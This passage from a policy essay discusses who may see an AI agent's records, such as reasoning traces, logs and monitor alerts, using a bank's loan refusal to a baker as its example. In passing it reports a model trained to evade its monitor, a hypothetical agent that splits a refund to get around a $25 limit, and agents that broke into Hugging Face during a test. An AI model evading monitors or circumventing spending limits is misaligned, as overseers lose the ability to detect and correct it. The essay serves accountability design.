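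The same method partly repaired the model that had learned to get past its monitor. The monitor's catch rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most of the cheating still went undetected, so avoiding this kind of training is better than relying on reversing it.

Eighty extra tokens per loan decision would cost the bank almost nothing. Developers stand to lose more, because they may have to give up designs that reason better or more cheaply without text while their competitors adopt them. Korbak and colleagues also think that training a model's reasoning directly might sometimes make the model safer, and that a commitment never to do so could rule out useful methods. They suggest that developers weigh any loss of monitorability against such gains, and explain publicly why they have released a model whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

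## Who should be able to demand which records?

Trade secrets, privacy and the risk that disclosure will make reasoning traces less candid are reasons to control access to an agent's records, but they don't apply equally to every record or every reader. A law could open all records to everyone, open activity logs but never reasoning traces, give different people different access, or open records only after an incident or a plausible complaint.

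### Everything, or only the activity log

The best argument for publishing all records is that people wouldn't need to know what to ask for. The baker would never think to request a passage about roadworks, but if the bank published her file, she or a neighbour on Mill Street could come across it. Chen and colleagues, who don't favour full disclosure, list other benefits. Engineers could trace the reasoning of a self-driving car that caused a collision, and outsiders could spot a hiring tool that uses biased criteria.

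DeepSeek moved towards openness by showing all R1 users the model's reasoning traces, but only for their own questions. Publishing the baker's file would reveal to the whole town what she pays her assistant and which café owes her money. Chen and colleagues add that attackers could search traces for weaknesses, and that readers without expertise might trust a fluent but flawed trace. Open access makes more sense for an agent that handles nothing private, such as a coding agent that works only on a public open-source project.

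The case for opening only the activity log is that an auditor can check it against other records, it reveals less to rivals than reasoning traces do, and opening it gives developers no new reason to make traces look harmless. Neely (2026), a consultant, comes close to this position in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, arguing that the first things to establish in a disputed deal are who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened. A log and a record of permissions can show this without the reasoning trace. Neely's example is a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could approve refunds under $25. Software outside the model let an $18 refund through and blocked one for $40.

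But suppose that after the block, the agent sends two refund requests for $20 each. Both are under the limit, so both go through, and the log shows nothing wrong. The customer may have returned two items, or the agent may have split the refund to get around the limit, which would be a more serious problem for its operator than the loss of $40. An investigator would want to read the trace to find out which happened, and a rule that closed traces to everyone would prevent that.

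### Access that depends on who asks

A set of traces that would be valuable to a rival developer is of no commercial use to a judge. This is the main argument for tiers, and Chen and colleagues proposed a detailed version in March 2025:

- Academic researchers would get full raw traces, along with data such as the model's confidence scores. They would have to anonymise personal data, pass an ethics review for sensitive subjects, and agree not to redistribute or sell the traces.
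- Businesses would buy restricted access. The price would rise with the risk of the use, the number of queries and the size of the company. Outside audits and digital watermarks, which help to trace leaks, would enforce the terms. A business that broke them could face a fine of up to 200% of its licence fee and lose access permanently.
- General users would get a concise step-by-step version in plain language, with a warning not to rely on it for medical, financial or legal decisions unless a qualified person had checked it. They could switch between a simpler and a more detailed view.

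These tiers are for people who use a model, so the baker doesn't belong to any of them. The bank would be in the business tier and would pay to see the reasoning behind its own decision. Even if the baker counted as a general user, her version of the trace would leave out "speculative detours", which a developer might well take to include the roadworks. Chen and colleagues would have regulators oversee transparency figures and impose penalties, but they don't mention courts or give regulators a right to read traces. A university researcher could therefore see more of the baker's trace than the supervisor investigating her bank.

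Bengio and colleagues start with what should be recorded rather than who should see it. Their auditability principle, published in July 2026, is that "authorised parties" should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. The log should therefore include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it found influenced its decisions. Under this principle, the bank would have recorded the €25,000 option and how the search about Mill Street affected the refusal. The record of the search's effect might not be faithful, though, if it came only from the model's own account.

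The principle doesn't define "authorised parties". Bengio and colleagues give two examples from industry. The first is Google's proposal for secure logs for the organisation that operates the agent, which would include intermediate reasoning "where feasible". The second is OpenAI's action ledger for users, which would save them from approving each step. Neither is meant for affected people like the baker. Unless a law or contract named them as authorised parties, a bank could follow the principle fully without showing her any records.

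Tiers also do little to specify when someone may look at records. If a regulator could read traces just because it is a regulator, its staff could browse the files of people who had never complained and whose bank was not under suspicion.

### Access after an incident or a complaint

If outsiders could open records only after something had gone wrong, they would never read most of them. A bank that makes 50,000 loan decisions a year and receives 100 plausible complaints would have to open only 100 files, which would limit both cost and loss of privacy. Similarly, investigators listen to cockpit recordings only after an accident or a serious incident.

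If records can be opened only after a complaint, harm that nobody notices will go unexamined. Suppose the bank's agent wrongly refuses 20 applicants because of the streets they live on, and sends each a plausible letter giving cash flow as the reason. If each applicant has a 5% chance of complaining, there is a 36% chance that none will. Auditors and regulators therefore need to be able to open a random sample of files without waiting for a complaint.

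The rule can also be circular, because the evidence that would make a complaint plausible may be in the file the complainant wants to see. The threshold should therefore be low. The baker might have to show only that an agent made or shaped the decision, and give one specific reason to doubt it, such as that nobody had asked for her December accounts.

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but the Australian government did not. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review sets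 no reporting rule or start date.

Any reporting deadline would need to be shorter than the time companies keep their logs. If a company deletes logs after 30 days, a report within 15 days leaves time to save them.

In October, a separate parliamentary inquiry into AI recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The government would then not have to rely on companies to report their own incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting.

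The committee's final report followed on 24 November. It made more than 40 recommendations, including an AI Safety Regulator, and none is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 22 is the most relevant to agents. As Neely describes it, the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when an agent does something they would otherwise be responsible for. A bank could then not blame its agent for a bad decision. But in Neely's description, the recommendation doesn't cover which records the responsible party must keep, so an Australian baker might know whom to sue but have no evidence.

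### A division by record and reader

Tiers and triggers work better together. The reader's role can determine which records they see and whether they can take copies, while a complaint or incident allows access to a particular person's file. Auditors and regulators can also inspect random samples.

In the table, someone who may only inspect a record can take notes away. Copies may be redacted, and their use may be restricted. "Explanation only" means the deployer describes the relevant content without showing the record. Affected people get only material about themselves, and courts get only material relevant to the case.

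| Record | Auditor | Regulator | Court | Affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, including rejected plans | Inspect: shows whether the agent set out to follow policy | Copy: may be evidence of a breach | Copy: shows which options the agent considered | Explanation only (disputed): mostly describes the deployer's procedure |
| Raw reasoning trace | Inspect (disputed): gives leads, but large sets are valuable to rivals | Inspect (disputed): useful, but the legal power is uncertain | Copy (disputed): one case needs few traces, but the provider may claim secrecy | Copy (disputed): the person can correct errors about themselves |
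| Reasoning summary | Copy: helps in choosing which traces to read | Copy: same reason | Copy: allows comparison with the trace | Copy: readable without an expert |
| Scratch notes and drafts | Inspect: reveal estimates and gaps | Inspect: reveal what the final output left out | Copy (disputed): may contradict the decision, but may be tentative | Copy (disputed): the person can supply missing facts, but may mistake a draft for an offer |
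| Messages between agents | Inspect: show where an instruction went wrong | Copy: show which company's agent did what | Copy: show what evidence the agent looked for | Explanation only (disputed): may reveal business methods |
| Activity log | Copy: the auditor must match it with other records | Copy: needed to reconstruct events | Copy: establishes the order of events | Copy: the person can spot wrong data |
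| Monitor alerts | Inspect: show what the monitor caught and missed | Copy: show whether the company acted on warnings | Copy: show what the company knew | None (disputed): many are false, and details could help people evade the monitor |
| Other people's files | Inspect: needed to find patterns, with codes for names | Inspect: same reason | Inspect: a sample, if the claim depends on comparison | None: would breach other people's privacy |

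An affected person can take a copy of a trace, but a regulator can only inspect traces, because of what a leak could expose. The baker would receive a few lines about herself, while a regulator might read thousands of traces, and a leak of those could help rivals and expose many customers. A regulator that brings a case could still copy the traces it needs as evidence.

The bank might object to giving her even those lines, because they may not show why the agent refused the loan and she could take them as proof of the reason. The bank could attach a note with that warning. If it withheld the lines, she couldn't correct the agent's outdated information about the roadworks, whether or not that information decided the case.

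In the EU, a regulator's access to reasoning traces depends partly on whether they count as logs. Regulators in Britain are in a weaker position. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of redress.

Alerts are a harder case than they appear in the table. If three out of four are false, sending every alert to the person concerned would cause a lot of needless alarm and some hopeless lawsuits. But the unreviewed alert about location is among the most useful items in the baker's file. One solution is to withhold alerts by default but let whoever decides a dispute release any that are relevant to it.

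### The baker's file, divided

The baker would receive the log entries about her, including the late payment, so she could check whether the payment was hers. She would also get the reasoning summary, the note that the agent had estimated her December accounts, and the passage about the roadworks. The bank would explain roughly how far her cash flow fell short and tell her that the agent had researched trading conditions on her street. She could then correct the file and ask for a new decision. She would not see the alert or anyone else's file.

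The bank's auditor is less interested in her case than in cases like it. The auditor would take a copy of the activity log for all small-business applications, with codes in place of names, and match it with the credit bureau's records. The auditor would then inspect several hundred traces, including those behind refusals just below the threshold, where an improper factor is most likely to change the result. The auditor would also ask why nobody had reviewed the alert about location, and how many other alerts had gone unread.

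The financial regulator would receive the same log and the full history of alerts. It can compare banks, which neither the baker nor the auditor can do. If five banks rent the same model and all five refuse more applicants on streets with roadworks, the fault may be in the model, in which case correcting one bank's lending policy would not fix it. The regulator would inspect a sample of traces at each bank and could open the baker's file if she complained.

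A court would get copies of nearly everything in her file that still existed, including the trace, the message to the subagent and the alert, with restrictions on who could read them. If she claimed that the agent penalised certain streets, the court could also order the bank to give an expert a sample of other applicants' files. It could also order reruns of her application. Sixty reruns of an eleven-minute task take eleven hours of computer time, and the bank could run many at once.

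The draft that offered her €25,000 no longer exists, so nobody would receive it. The reruns might show whether the agent tends to consider a smaller loan, but not what it wrote that day.

### Who pays and who decides

Chen and colleagues warn that generating, storing and checking detailed traces could be expensive enough to make some real-time uses impractical. For the bank, though, storage would cost only about $2 a month if each of the 50,000 applications had a 2-megabyte file, for a total of 100 gigabytes at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

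Reading the records costs far more than keeping them. METR's analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in cost $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although those transcripts were unusually long. A duty to keep every record but read only some would therefore cost much less than a duty to read them all.

Neely would limit costs by requiring full records only from agents that spend money, commit a business to something or advise a customer. A chat log would be enough for an agent that books meetings. This rule is reasonable for many small firms, but it depends on the task the agent is assigned. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test and did none of the three things on Neely's list. A better rule would also depend on what the agent could do if it misbehaved, such as reach the internet or read private files.

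The bank chose to use an agent, so it should pay for making the records, keeping them and giving the baker her copy. Having the bank pay for an audit is more awkward, because an auditor who depends on the bank for future work has a reason to be lenient. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can avoid this problem by appointing a "skilled person" to examine a firm and making the firm pay.

Disputes over access should be decided by a body that is cheaper to use than a court and can read the contested record in confidence. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints from consumers and small businesses, is close to this. Complaining is free, and the ombudsman can require documents and take a firm's failure to supply them into account in the decision. To handle agent records, the service would also need technical staff to interpret traces and order reruns. It would have to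 report signs of a wider pattern to the regulator, because a single complaint is not enough to establish whether an agent discriminates.

### When the record is missing

A bank may have deleted a record on a lawful schedule, before anyone complained. Punishing it would be unfair, but the baker should not lose just because the evidence is gone. A better remedy is to make the bank decide her application again, with a person checking the result and a full record kept, since that would give her most of what she wants.

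If the bank deleted the record after she complained, whoever decides the dispute should be able to presume that the record supported her. Under EU product liability law, courts similarly presume that a product was defective when a company withholds evidence.

The bank may also have broken a rule by never making the record. If so, the penalty has to be large enough that the bank does not profit from the record's absence. Suppose the baker would have a 60% chance of winning €30,000 with a proper log and no case without one. Keeping the log would then cost the bank €18,000 on average. If the fine for not keeping it is €5,000, the bank saves an average of €13,000 by breaking the rule.

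Nobody can be punished for failing to keep a record that no rule required. Regulation B, which implements the US ban on credit discrimination, offers a model for such a rule. It requires lenders to keep each application and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating" it for 25 months for consumers and usually 12 months for small businesses. A credit report clearly qualifies. A note that the agent used to estimate December's takings probably does too, but a lender could argue that a reasoning trace is part of the evaluation and not information used in it.

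### Small firms and encrypted traces

A letting agency with six employees, unlike a bank, has no lawyers who can negotiate with a model provider. Suppose the agency rents a tenant-screening agent from a software company, which rents the model from the provider. When a rejected tenant asks for the reasoning trace, the agency or the software company may have it only as an encrypted file that the model provider alone can read.

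According to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the companies that develop AI have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy it, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent it. For an encrypted trace, that is the provider. A workable rule might be:

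1. The agency turns on reasoning summaries, records the model version, and saves the log and the encrypted trace, or has the software company do so.
2. When a tenant complains, the agency suspends deletion and forwards the request and the encrypted file to the provider within a week.
3. The provider decrypts the file and sends the relevant passages to the tenant, or the whole trace to a regulator or court. It need not go through the agency.
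4. If the provider claims that a passage is a trade secret, the provider has to defend the claim, not the agency.

An agency that had met its own obligations would not be penalised for a provider's refusal, though it would still be accountable for the rejection. The provider would have to keep its decryption keys for as long as its customers must keep their files. Legislation would have to set these rules, because a firm with six employees has to accept the provider's standard terms and can't negotiate them by contract.

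Providers would reasonably object that thousands of small requests cost money and that a rival could pose as a rejected tenant to get traces. They could cover the cost by charging deployers a small fee for each request, and a rival would have to apply for a great many flats to collect a useful set.

The agency could avoid the problem by choosing a product that runs on an open-weight model, because the software company could then save the raw trace itself. The agency could require this in the contract before screening its first tenant.
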